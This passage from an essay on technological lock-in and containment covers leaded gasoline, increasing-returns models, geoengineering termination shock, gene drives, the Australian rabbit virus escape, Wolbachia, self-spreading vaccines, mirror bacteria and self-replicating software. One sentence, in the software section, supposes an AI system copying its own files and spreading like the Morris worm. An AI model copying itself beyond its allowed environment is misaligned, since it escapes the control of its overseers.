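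Links between systems also make it hard to go back to an earlier technology. *Momentum*, an essay on technology studies, describes how Americans who adopted the car also built remote suburbs and dismantled public transportation. The dense cities that buses and trolleys used to serve no longer exist, so a commuter who would happily give up her car may have no other way to get to work.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, called the combined effect technological momentum. He argued that society has considerable influence over a young system, but that a large, mature one increasingly shapes the society around it. His early example was the German chemical industry. Its engineers had learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure, and after the First World War they had the plants, staff and skills to look for other uses for the technique. They used it to make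 methanol, then gasoline from coal. When cheap oil made the gasoline uneconomic, the combine IG Farben protected its investment by signing a contract in 1933 in which the new Nazi government guaranteed a price. Momentum differs from the stricter kinds of technological determinism because engineers and managers made every one of these choices, and a different group of managers might have closed the plant.

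Once an industry is profitable, its owners will also defend it. In 1925, as the United States was settling on leaded gasoline, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead was as grave a threat to public health as infectious disease. According to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, he predicted that the poisoning would be so gradual that people would be slow to notice it. The leading authority on lead in the 1930s was Robert Kehoe, a medical adviser to the company that sold the additive. His findings led to an official safety limit that was wrong. Collingridge used the case to show what can happen when a few experts dominate a field.

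In 1979 Herbert Needleman began publishing results from the discarded milk teeth of thousands of children. Children living among heavy traffic had up to five times as much lead as those in leafy suburbs, and the more exposed children scored four points lower on average in IQ tests, according to Sutton's history of leaded gasoline in *Chemistry World*. City and suburban children differ in other ways, so the comparison alone could not prove that lead caused the lower scores. The Lead Industries Association asked Congress to delay or abandon planned legislation. Leaded gasoline was sold somewhere in the world for about a hundred years, and opponents campaigned against it for nearly as long.

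*Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000), which deals with the nuclear industry, concludes that policymakers should pay much more attention to keeping infrastructure reversible and adaptable. Collingridge would have agreed, but leaded gasoline suggests that his dilemma does not cover every case, because Henderson foresaw the harm while the fuel was still new and lacked the power to stop it.

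### How a small lead becomes permanent

A technology can become locked in even if no company defends it and nobody has sunk money into it. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He studied technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. Pearson (2016) lists Arthur's four sources of increasing returns: scale, because longer production runs cut costs; learning, because makers and users gain experience; adaptation, because people come to expect the popular technology to last; and network effects, because a telephone is more useful if one's friends have one too.

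In a simple version of the model, people choose one after another between technologies A and B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. A person who initially prefers B will therefore choose A once it is more than 20 adopters ahead, because that lead adds more than the 2-point difference between the technologies.

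| A's lead over B | How much more A is worth to people who like A | How much more A is worth to people who like B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 10 | 3 | −1 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 21 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 102 | 98 |

If the two types of adopter arrive in random order, each new adopter raises or lowers A's lead by one. Eventually one technology gets 21 ahead, and everyone chooses it from then on. This takes 441 adopters (21 × 21) on average, assuming that people who find the two technologies equally good choose the one they naturally prefer. At the start, both technologies are equally likely to win, but if A gets 10 ahead, its chance of winning rises to about 74 percent, even though people's tastes are still evenly balanced.

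The table also shows Collingridge's dilemma in numbers. At the start, a government could have got everyone to choose B by paying the people who like A a subsidy of slightly more than 2 each. Once A is 1,000 ahead, it would have to pay even the people who like B more than 98 each.

However, lock-in does no harm in this version. If 1,000 people have all chosen A, the next person gets 110 or 108 from it, depending on taste. If the 1,000 had divided evenly, the next person would get at most 60 from either technology. Lock-in is harmful only when the losing technology has more potential. Suppose instead that everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 8, but each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of A or 0.3 to the value of B. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 1,000 adopters, A is worth 110, but B would have been worth 308 if they had all chosen it instead.

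Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, economists who have long criticized such models, doubt that this happens often. If B has so much potential, someone can make money by getting it started. In the example, the owner of B could pay the first adopter slightly more than 2, the next slightly more than 1.7, and so on. After the owner had paid seven adopters a total of about 8, B would be the better choice for everybody.

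In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the most famous example, the claim that typists are stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although August Dvorak's layout is faster. They found the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard weak. The best-known trial, by the US Navy, had poor controls, and Dvorak may have been involved in it. A government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on his layout. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people may regret a choice in hindsight, but they count it as a market failure only if someone could have known better at the time and done something about it.

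Liebowitz and Margolis's reply is convincing for keyboards, where the typist who would benefit is also the customer, but much less so for the harms Collingridge had in mind. He assumed that nobody knows better when the choice is made, so he most wanted to avoid the outcomes that they set aside as mere regrets. Leaded gasoline also harmed children who had never bought any. A company with a cleaner fuel could not charge those children for the benefit, so it had less reason to pay early adopters.

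### When stopping is the danger

Stopping an entrenched technology is usually expensive because people must replace it. The world could become so dependent on solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth, that stopping it would do physical damage. In the best-known proposal, aircraft would release sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny reflective particles. No government has done this on a large scale.

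The particles would fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. Because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, the program would hide more warming each year that people went on emitting it. If the program then stopped suddenly, much of that warming would arrive within a decade or two. Climate researchers call this termination shock.

Andy Jones and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, compared how 11 climate models respond when solar dimming suddenly stops. In each, carbon dioxide rose by 1 percent a year for 50 years while a dimmer sun held the temperature steady, and then the dimming ended. All 11 models warmed rapidly afterward, fastest over land and at high latitudes. To study the effect on wildlife, Christopher Trisos and colleagues (2018) modeled the release of 5 million tons of sulfur dioxide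 a year from 2020 to 2070, followed by a sudden stop, and calculated how fast species would have to move to stay in the same temperature. The global median rose above 10 kilometers a year. In regions especially rich in species, the required speed was more than double that under ordinary climate change.

The shock depends on how much warming the program offsets and how quickly it ends. Suppose it offsets 1°C, and 0.7°C of this returns in the first decade after a sudden stop. If the world were otherwise warming by 0.25°C a decade, roughly its recent rate, it would warm almost four times as fast during that decade. Phasing the program out evenly over 50 years would instead add about 0.2°C a decade.

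Researchers disagree about how likely a sudden stop is. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that earlier writers concentrated on the damage it would do and hardly considered its probability. Because the particles linger, operators would have some months to resume after an attack or accident. Parker and Irvine think the program would survive all but the most extreme catastrophes if a few powerful countries ran it by agreement and kept spare equipment.

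But Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra (2013) warn of a "double catastrophe", in which a war or pandemic destroys the ability to continue the program and the survivors then face rapid warming. The program might also have to run for a very long time. If the chance of permanent failure is 0.1 percent each year, the chance over a century is about 10 percent. If it is 1 percent each year, the chance over a century is about 63 percent. Nobody has good evidence for either annual figure. So although Parker and Irvine have shown that termination shock is easier to prevent than many people assumed, they have not shown that it is unlikely.

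Operators can end their dependence on geoengineering if emissions fall and someone removes enough carbon dioxide from the air, because there is then less and less warming to offset. Parson mentions the worry that cheap geoengineering would weaken governments' will to cut emissions. If it did, the program would be harder to end safely.

### Which risks escape the dilemma

Rich countries have cleaned up a good deal of pollution since Collingridge wrote, even though his dilemma seems to rule out nearly all effective regulation. Parson points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. Regulators may not understand a new kind of factory, but they can measure the gases from its chimney and know what those gases do. They still tend to act late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, and Parson admits that this pattern counts as success only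 if the environment can withstand the delay.

Nuclear power and civil aviation escape this problem for a different reason. Serious accidents are too rare and complicated for people to learn much about them in advance, but fairly few organizations run these systems, and almost everyone agrees that safety should be strict. Engineers can therefore add several layers of protection without knowing exactly which failure each will prevent. Parson compares some 4,000 projected cancer deaths from the Chernobyl accident with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal plants in 2010 alone. He concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge rare disasters and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons remain unsolved problems.

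This only partly refutes Collingridge, who had treated nuclear power as the leading example of his dilemma. Parson is counting deaths, while Collingridge also worried about a country ordering a fleet of reactors, finding that it doesn't need them and being unable to get its money back. That can happen even if the reactors are very safe.

Parson finds the dilemma much harder to escape when scientists discover a new way in which something familiar does harm, as they did with smog, acid rain and the effect of CFCs on ozone. By then the product is already in wide use, and its makers can exploit honest scientific doubt. Regulators also struggle when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, as with smartphones and driving, or when a vague label such as "nanotechnology" covers many activities. For such cases he suggests that governments intervene earlier, sometimes even at the research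 stage, with rules that they can tighten or loosen as they learn. He would also give technical agencies more authority.

Genus and Stirling draw nearly the opposite political lesson from the same dilemma. They think experts and established industries are often part of the problem, and they want the people a technology affects to have more influence over it. They fault Collingridge for never explaining how to identify these people or give them real power. They also acknowledge that his preference for small steps is poorly suited to climate change, which may require large, rapid ones. The history of leaded gasoline supports their distrust of experts with ties to an industry. But wider participation takes time, and Parson argues that officials may have to act before the public has much to discuss.

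### Entrenched or irreversible?

An entrenched technology can become easier as well as harder to replace. Power stations wear out, typists retire, and inventors find substitutes. In Arthur's model, A's victory is permanent only because nobody who has chosen it ever replaces it and people can't agree to switch together. In practice, people sometimes can. Swedish drivers couldn't safely move from the left side of the road to the right one at a time, so after years of preparation the whole country switched together on September 3, 1967.

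A physically irreversible loss does not ease with time in this way. If a factory poisons a species to extinction, the species is no easier to recover once the factory reaches the end of its life. A technology can also have irreversible effects before anyone depends on it, as the glowing flower would if it spread across a region.

People can also overestimate how entrenched a technology is. American planners who thought in 1970 that cars needed leaded gasoline were soon out of date, because refineries and carmakers adapted over the following decades. But the long delay had permanent effects, because government bans and drivers' switch to other fuel could not undo the lead exposure of children who had grown up beside busy roads in the 1960s.

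## Can a technology that copies itself be contained?

Leaded gasoline stopped spreading when refineries stopped making it, but a technology that copies itself can keep spreading after people stop making it. Containing it means dealing with the copies. How hard that is depends largely on the average number of successors each copy leaves, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number, or R.

If R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is below 1, the copies eventually die out. Each released copy leads to 1/(1 − R) copies on average, counting itself, so releasing 1,000 with an R of 0.5 produces about 2,000 in total. If R is above 1, the copies multiply until they run short of something they need, such as hosts or food, and the size of the release makes little difference to the outcome. When copies double every generation, releasing one instead of a thousand delays the outcome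 by only about ten generations.

A very small escape may still die out by chance, because the first few copies may leave no successors. If each copy leaves 1.5 successors on average (an R of 1.5), and the number varies randomly in a Poisson distribution, the descendants of a single copy will die out about 42 percent of the time. With ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 1 in 6,000. An accident involving a handful of organisms can therefore end the same way as a deliberate release of millions.

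To stop such a technology after release, people must bring R, the average number of successors each copy produces, below 1 everywhere it has spread. If R is 3, they must prevent more than two of every three successors. The surroundings may prevent some, as Brown and Duguid told Joy, but the copies may not run short of hosts until they have used up a whole continent's supply.

Engineers can sometimes choose an R below 1. The biotechnology company Oxitec released male mosquitoes in the Florida Keys carrying a gene that kills their female offspring. According to Popular Science's *The first US trial to release GMO mosquitoes just ended*, the gene lasted only about three generations. The effect continues only if the company keeps supplying eggs, so a regulator can end the program by stopping the deliveries.

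### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than half of a carrier's offspring, whereas an ordinary gene passes to half. Most recent designs use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. When an animal inherits the drive from one parent and an ordinary version of the gene from the other, the drive cuts the ordinary version, and the cell often repairs the cut by copying the drive into it.

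Suppose the drive does not affect its carriers' survival or reproduction, animals mate at random, and the drive converts a fraction c of the ordinary copies it is paired with. If the drive makes up a share p of all copies of the gene, then 2p(1 − p) of the animals have one copy of each kind. Half the gene copies in those animals are ordinary, so conversion adds c p(1 − p) to the drive's share, which becomes p + c p(1 − p) in the next generation. With c at 0.9, the drive spreads as follows.

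| Generation | Drive, starting at 1% | Drive, starting at 0.1% | Ordinary neutral gene, starting at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.4% | about 1% |
| 4 | 12.2% | 1.3% | about 1% |
| 6 | 37.3% | 4.6% | about 1% |
| 8 | 80.2% | 15.6% | about 1% |
| 10 | 99.2% | 45.3% | about 1% |
| 14 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | about 1% |

A release one tenth the size reaches the same point about four generations later, which for a mosquito is a matter of months.

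Real drives usually make their carriers less able to survive or reproduce. In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) give the condition for a rare drive to spread as f(1 + c) > 1, where f is how well carriers survive and reproduce compared with ordinary animals, and c is how often the drive converts the ordinary version of the gene it is paired with. The left side is R for a gene. While the drive is rare, nearly every copy is paired with an ordinary version, so it leaves f(1 + c) copies for every one that an ordinary gene leaves. A drive that converts 90 percent of the time can spread even if its carriers survive and reproduce only 53 percent as well as ordinary animals.

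The cell sometimes repairs the cut without copying the drive, leaving a small mutation that prevents the drive from recognizing the site. The animal's descendants inherit this resistance. Several scientists had suggested that resistance would keep drives from invading wild populations, and some implied that it could serve as a safeguard in experiments. Noble and colleagues tested this by simulating the release of 15 carriers into a population of 500. They gave the carriers a 10 percent fitness handicap and set the conversion rate at 0.5, toward the low end of what laboratories had reported.

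Resistance eventually overcame the drive, but only after the drive had typically reached a peak frequency of about 35 percent. Releasing ten animals made an invasion almost certain. Species with large broods need a bigger release, about 258 animals if 100 offspring typically survive to adulthood. The average peak stayed below 10 percent only if more than half of the population's gene copies were already resistant before the release. A survey of flour beetles had found resistance at frequencies from zero to 37.5 percent, with an average of about 10 percent.

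In a version of the model with five linked populations, one migrant every two generations made it nearly certain that the drive would reach another population. A field trial on a remote island could therefore spread the drive across the species' whole range. Even if resistance stops the drive from spreading, the resistant gene variants it created remain in the population.

These simulations leave out most of the local ecology, which could slow a drive considerably, and they cover only drives that alter a population. A drive that suppresses a population may wipe out its local hosts before any of them carry it elsewhere. But the basic finding doesn't depend on fine details. Laboratories had reported conversion rates from 0.37 to 0.99, and even at 0.37 a drive can start to spread unless it reduces its carriers' offspring by more than about a quarter.

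Kevin Esvelt, who worked on that study and was among the first to propose CRISPR gene drives, has become one of the most prominent critics of using them carelessly. New Zealand plans to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050 and was reportedly considering gene drives to do it. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warned that a self-spreading gene drive might not stay in the country. The brushtail possum, a pest in New Zealand, is native to Australia.

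### Drives designed to stay local

One way to keep a gene drive local is to make it spread only where it is already common. *Modelling daisy quorum drive* (de Haas, Kläy and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such high-threshold drives with ordinary drives, which can start from a few animals. If the threshold is 30 percent, a town can raise the drive's share above that by releasing many mosquitoes. Strays may bring it to 2 percent in the next town, where it will dwindle. The town can also reverse the drive's spread by releasing enough ordinary mosquitoes to push it back below 30 percent. *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems* (Champer, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examined several designs of this type. All of them give up the main attraction of a gene drive, that a small release is enough, but the need to breed so many animals also creates a chokepoint.

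Noble, Min and colleagues (2019), in *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations*, proposed a different method, which splits the drive into parts. In a three-part chain, A helps B spread and B helps C spread, but nothing helps A. Natural selection therefore makes A scarce if it reduces its carriers' fitness at all. B then loses its advantage, and C does too a little later. A longer chain lasts longer and spreads farther.

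Daisy-chain gene drives, which are designed to be temporary, have had less testing than their popularity suggests. *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines*, a 2020 assessment for the European Food Safety Authority, still classed them as theoretical. The parts of the chain keep their planned arrangement only under ideal conditions, so Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues (2022) modeled the effects of resistance and weaker DNA cutting in *Daisy-chain gene drives*. A fault that let one part copy itself would make the drive permanent.

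Some researchers have suggested releasing a second gene drive to cut out the genes added by a harmful first one. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that the second drive would leave its own engineered material in the population. It might undo the harm, but it would not restore the population's original genetic makeup.

Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes anywhere, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Target Malaria, a research consortium, has eliminated caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, a main carrier of malaria in Africa, with drives that leave females sterile or produce mostly males, News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports. UA.News adds that Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. Burkina Faso suspended the project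 in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety and scientific sovereignty.

Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, so delaying a gene drive that could reduce it would also do harm. Wide spread is least of a problem for a malaria drive, because its makers want to reach every population of the mosquito, and Noble and colleagues thought self-spreading drives were best suited to that purpose. But mosquitoes cross borders, and Target Malaria is also carrying out preparatory studies in Ghana, which borders Burkina Faso. If Ghana approved a release, Burkina Faso's refusal would do little to keep the drive out of the country.

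### The rabbit virus

In 1995, Australia lost control of a self-spreading natural virus during a trial. The virus, first reported in China in 1984, causes rabbit hemorrhagic disease, and scientists wanted to use it against the country's rabbits, which were a pest. A settler had introduced rabbits for hunting in 1859, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, estimates that there were 300 million by 1995. An earlier virus, myxoma, had killed millions in the 1950s before the survivors became resistant.

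In March 1995 CSIRO began field trials of the virus inside a quarantine area on Wardang Island, off South Australia. Workers checked the fences daily and tested wild rabbits outside the pens. The agency planned to release the virus on the mainland in 1998 if all went well.

Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) traces the virus's escape to an experiment that began on September 13. A few warm days then brought out the insects. By September 24 blowflies just outside the quarantine area carried the virus, and on September 29 staff found an infected rabbit on the island's northeast coast. They poisoned the rabbits, destroyed their burrows and recorded the last active case on the island on October 19. But infected rabbits had been found on the nearby mainland since October 12, and on October 28 the disease appeared at Yunta, about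 300 kilometers away. The virus from Yunta matched the island's genetically, while the one from the nearby coast differed slightly. The simplest explanation is that insects carried the virus directly from the island to Yunta.

The staff eradicated the disease on the island, but it had already reached the mainland. Officials planned to eradicate it there too, but abandoned the plans because of the area involved and the likely cost (Carman, Garner and colleagues, *Viral haemorrhagic disease of rabbits and human health*, 1998). Mutze, Cooke and Alexander were already counting rabbits at one site in the Flinders Ranges, where numbers fell by 95 percent in November alone (*The Initial Impact of Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease on European Rabbit Populations*, 1998). The virus then crossed Queensland at 91 kilometers a month or more (Story, Berman and colleagues, *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease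 on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations*, 2004). It slowed in the inland summer, probably because heat destroys it, but this only delayed its spread.

Many Australian farmers were delighted, and earlier tests had found no other species that the virus could infect. But Australia lost the option of waiting until 1998, so if the remaining trials had turned up a reason to hold the virus back, nobody could have acted on it.

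New Zealand lost control of the virus when unknown people smuggled it in and farmers passed it around. A group that included ten regional councils had applied in 1996 to import it, and the Ministry of Agriculture refused on July 2, 1997. By late August, rabbits were dying of it near Cromwell, in the South Island. New Zealand Geographic's *A virus to cure a plague* includes a later interview with Sally Young, who owned, with her husband, the farm where officials first found the disease. She said a man telephoned after the refusal, and when she asked flippantly whether he had some virus for them, he said he might.

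Ministry staff converged on four farms but were already saying in private that they could not eradicate the rabbit disease RHD, according to the Otago Daily Times' *1997*. The government soon accepted this and legalised the virus. Farmers could then buy it, Peden notes in *Rabbits killed by RHD*.

The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998) treats the smuggling as a failure of the whole system. Over 18 years the government had shifted the full cost of rabbit control onto farmers while its ministers praised biological remedies. The ministry then accepted that the virus would not endanger people or other species, but refused it partly because it might not work well, a test that officials had not applied to earlier introductions. The Commissioner argued that biosecurity laws rely largely on voluntary compliance, so people need to find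 them fair.

This explanation fits the farmers who spread the virus better than it fits the original smuggler. Widespread resentment matters a great deal when a law needs most people to obey it, but one person breaking the law is enough to introduce a virus. Even if New Zealand had won over 99 farmers in 100, it could still have had the disease by spring.

Although the release could not be undone, much of its benefit was temporary, and rabbit numbers did not stay low in either country. In New Zealand the first outbreaks often killed more than 90 percent of rabbits, according to Landcare Research's *The increasing problem of rabbits*. By 2007, Te Ara's *Rabbits* reports, some rabbits were showing immunity and some farmers had gone back to poison.

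### Mosquitoes that carry *Wolbachia*

Public health workers in more than a dozen countries have deliberately released another self-spreading organism, the bacterium *Wolbachia*, with much better results. *Wolbachia* lives inside the cells of many insects. It is not naturally common in *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads most dengue fever, but some strains make that mosquito much worse at transmitting the disease. Infected mothers pass the bacterium to their young. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, her eggs fail to hatch, so infected females have an advantage wherever infected males are common.

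*Wolbachia* has a natural threshold for spreading. Suppose that infection makes a female lose 20 percent of her eggs, and that an uninfected female loses all of hers if her mate is infected. If a share p of males carry the bacterium, infected females keep 80 percent of their eggs and uninfected females keep a share 1 − p on average. The bacterium spreads only when p is above 20 percent, and below that it tends to disappear.

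The best evidence that *Wolbachia* prevents disease comes from Yogyakarta, Indonesia. Adi Utarini and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Wolbachia-Infected Mosquito Deployments for the Control of Dengue*, divided much of the city into 24 areas and released infected mosquitoes in 12 chosen at random. Dengue was 77 percent less common in the treated areas over the following 27 months, and hospital admissions for it were 86 percent lower. Mosquitoes and people moved between areas, so the trial may have understated the effect.

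The threshold also kept the bacterium fairly local in Cairns, Australia. Tom Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Local introduction and heterogeneous spatial spread of dengue-suppressing Wolbachia*, found that it spread only 100 to 200 meters a year from the two larger release areas and did not persist in the smallest. A city could in principle remove the bacterium by releasing enough uninfected mosquitoes to push the infected share below the threshold. No city has tried this, and residents might object to the release of millions of mosquitoes that can carry dengue.

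### Self-spreading vaccines

Some scientists want to vaccinate wild animals with a harmless virus that passes from one animal to the next, because nobody can inject enough of them one at a time. Scott Nuismer and James Bull (2020) argue in *Self-disseminating vaccines to suppress zoonoses* that this could stop diseases such as Lassa fever in the rodents and bats that carry them, before people are infected.

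Spanish researchers tried such a vaccine against the rabbit disease that escaped from Wardang, testing it on a small island. Rabbits are native to Spain, where hunters value them and the Iberian lynx depends on them for food. Juan Torres and colleagues (2001) report in *First field trial of a transmissible recombinant vaccine against myxomatosis and rabbit hemorrhagic disease* that they vaccinated 76 of about 300 rabbits. Roughly half of the others developed antibodies without an injection, and the researchers saw no ill effects. The trial was too small and brief to show much about what the virus would do over many years.

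At the same time, Australian scientists were working on a contagious virus that would make rabbits sterile. Elena Angulo and Brian Cooke (2002), in *First synthesize new viruses then regulate their release?*, pointed out that either country's virus might reach the other. Australia would then lose its control over a pest, or the other country would lose a native animal.

Advocates reply that a vaccine doesn't need an R above 1 to be useful. With an R of 0.5, each vaccinated animal protects two in total, including itself, and with an R of 0.9 it protects ten. Either vaccine should die out when people stop supplying it. However, the vaccine that saves more work has a smaller margin of safety. A mutation would have to double the spread of the first vaccine for it to reach an R of 1 and just sustain itself, while an increase of about 11 percent would be enough for the second.

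In *Eroding norms over release of self-spreading viruses*, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues (2022) object mainly that these viruses mutate too readily to be used safely and predictably in the open. They also argue that funding the work weakens a long-standing norm against releasing them. The oral polio vaccine, a weakened live virus that sometimes passes between people, supports part of their case. It has prevented millions of cases of paralysis, but where few people are immune, it can circulate for long enough to become dangerous again. In 2020, strains descended from the vaccine paralyzed more than a thousand people, while wild polio caused 140 cases.

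### The warning about mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA with "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse the handedness of all these molecules. No one has made one, but some laboratories had taken early steps towards it by December 2024, when 38 scientists warned against it in the journal *Science*. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) says that the ability to make one was at least a decade away. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the 38 had regarded creating mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds while studying the risks.

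Their argument concerns both parts of R: how fast the organism would multiply and how often something would kill it. A mirror bacterium could digest fewer of the nutrients around it than an ordinary bacterium could, so it would probably grow slowly. But the viruses that infect bacteria and the microbes that eat them rely on the shapes of molecules, so they might not recognize it. Animal and plant immune systems might also fail to respond properly, so it could cause lethal infections in many species. Most antibiotics have a handedness too, so they would probably do little against it.

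Slow growth would not be enough to make a mirror bacterium safe. A bacterium reproduces by dividing in two, so its numbers rise if fewer than half of its daughter cells die before dividing. Suppose a mirror bacterium divides ten times more slowly than ordinary bacteria, but only 10 percent of its daughter cells die before dividing. Each cell then leaves 1.8 successors on average, and the population grows. If starvation killed 60 percent of the daughter cells, each cell would leave 0.8 on average and the population would die out. The dispute is mostly about which death rate is more realistic, and the answer may differ between a pond and a human bloodstream.

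Scientists can't directly test how dangerous mirror bacteria would be without making them. The Straits Times article, by authors at the National University of Singapore, acknowledges that many of the risks are extrapolations. According to kz24.news' Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have noted that a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also hinder some of the ways in which bacteria infect cells. Even someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely has little reason to want the experiment, because mirror bacteria would offer few benefits beyond the achievement of making them. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who says that nearly everyone in the field agrees.

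Proposals to restrict other mirror-image research have met more resistance. Mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a leading maker of mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Mirror of the unknown* (2025) that a distant danger should not halt research on such molecules. Most of those who issued the warning also want to protect this work. But the same methods would bring researchers closer to making a mirror cell, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which work to restrict and which only to monitor.

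By late 2026, restraint on mirror life had broad support but little legal force. Researchers and funders have signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that nobody should create mirror life unless new research convincingly shows it to be safe. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium, and scientists met again in Singapore in late September to work on recommendations.

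The firmest rule is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which in July prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It does not ban privately funded work, which would take further legislation to prohibit, and it generally does not restrict purely computational research. No binding international ban exists.

These gaps are less serious while no small group can do the task, which would take money, scarce skills and years of work. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that mirror life could arrive in 10 to 30 years. It could come sooner. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota used nonliving chemicals to build a simple synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations, although it was neither mirror-image nor fully alive. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company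 Anthropic, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could speed up the work considerably.

RAND researchers argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Homeland Security News Wire) that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterward. They want the United States to approach China early and openly, since materials and expertise are too widespread for secrecy to work. Their conclusion follows if mirror organisms would multiply outdoors (R above 1). Waiting would be safe if R were below 1, but nobody can promise that it would be.

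### Self-replicating machines

Machines that copy themselves were among Joy's main fears. He drew on the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) described molecular machines that might use up the living world to make copies of themselves, a scenario that became known as gray goo. Drexler later played down the risk of such an accident. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories could build things molecule by molecule without any machine that could reproduce on its own, and that deliberate misuse was a greater concern than an accident.

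Nothing close to gray goo exists. The engineer Adrian Bowyer founded RepRap, a project to design a 3D printer that makes many of its own plastic parts, but someone still has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble each new printer. Sam Kriegman and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, showed that small clusters of frog cells can sweep loose cells into piles that become new clusters. The clusters did this only in a dish where researchers supplied the loose cells, and the process stopped after a few generations.

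Software has come much closer to what Joy feared, because a program needs no raw materials, only computers that will run it. The same would be true of an AI system that copied its own files. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread by itself to an estimated 6,000 machines, around a tenth of the internet at the time. Administrators largely stopped it within days by disconnecting their computers and sharing repairs. This worked because each repaired machine was one fewer host and the machines' owners wanted the program gone.

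## What makes the ability to build a technology spread?

Unlike Robert Morris's computer program, which copied itself, most technologies spread only when more people learn to build them. People may learn the method because the inventor publishes it or somebody leaks it, or they may work it out themselves. After that, building the technology usually becomes cheaper, manufacturers turn the hard steps into equipment anyone can buy, and more people get the right training.

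### From one maker to many

Secrecy slows publication only as long as everyone who knows the secret keeps it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union before the Americans tested it.

Rediscovery is slow while few people work in a field and nobody is sure that the technology can be built. The first success removes that doubt. The historian Michael Dennis observes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that anyone struggling to build a nuclear weapon now at least knows it is possible. Outsiders can also build on what the inventors choose to release. In 1945 the American government published an official account of the bomb project that barely mentioned sensitive subjects such as plutonium chemistry. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, physicists in Pennsylvania used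 the account as the starting point for a series of seminars, worked out what they could of the missing material, and by early 1946 had compiled their notes into a book for publication.

The cost of building a technology tends to fall because later builders can avoid approaches that failed for the first builder and buy equipment that the first builder had to invent. It stays high if the technology needs a scarce material or a large plant.

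Simpler tools can remove the need for skill. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. In its early years, a laboratory using PCR needed a technician with "golden hands", who had learned through long practice to make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, and a new user now only has to learn how to run it.

Where no such machine exists, the obstacle is training, which usually requires a teacher. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often could not build one until they hired one of his students. American weapons laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good bomb designer, and Dennis reports that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 such designers.

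A technology can seem safely out of reach until the last of several obstacles disappears. Suppose 10 million people have read the instructions for building something, one in 100 of them can afford the materials, and one in 100 has the skill. If money and skill are unrelated, 1,000 people can build it. A kit that replaces the skill would raise that number to 100,000 without any leak or change in price.

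### If nuclear weapons were easy to make

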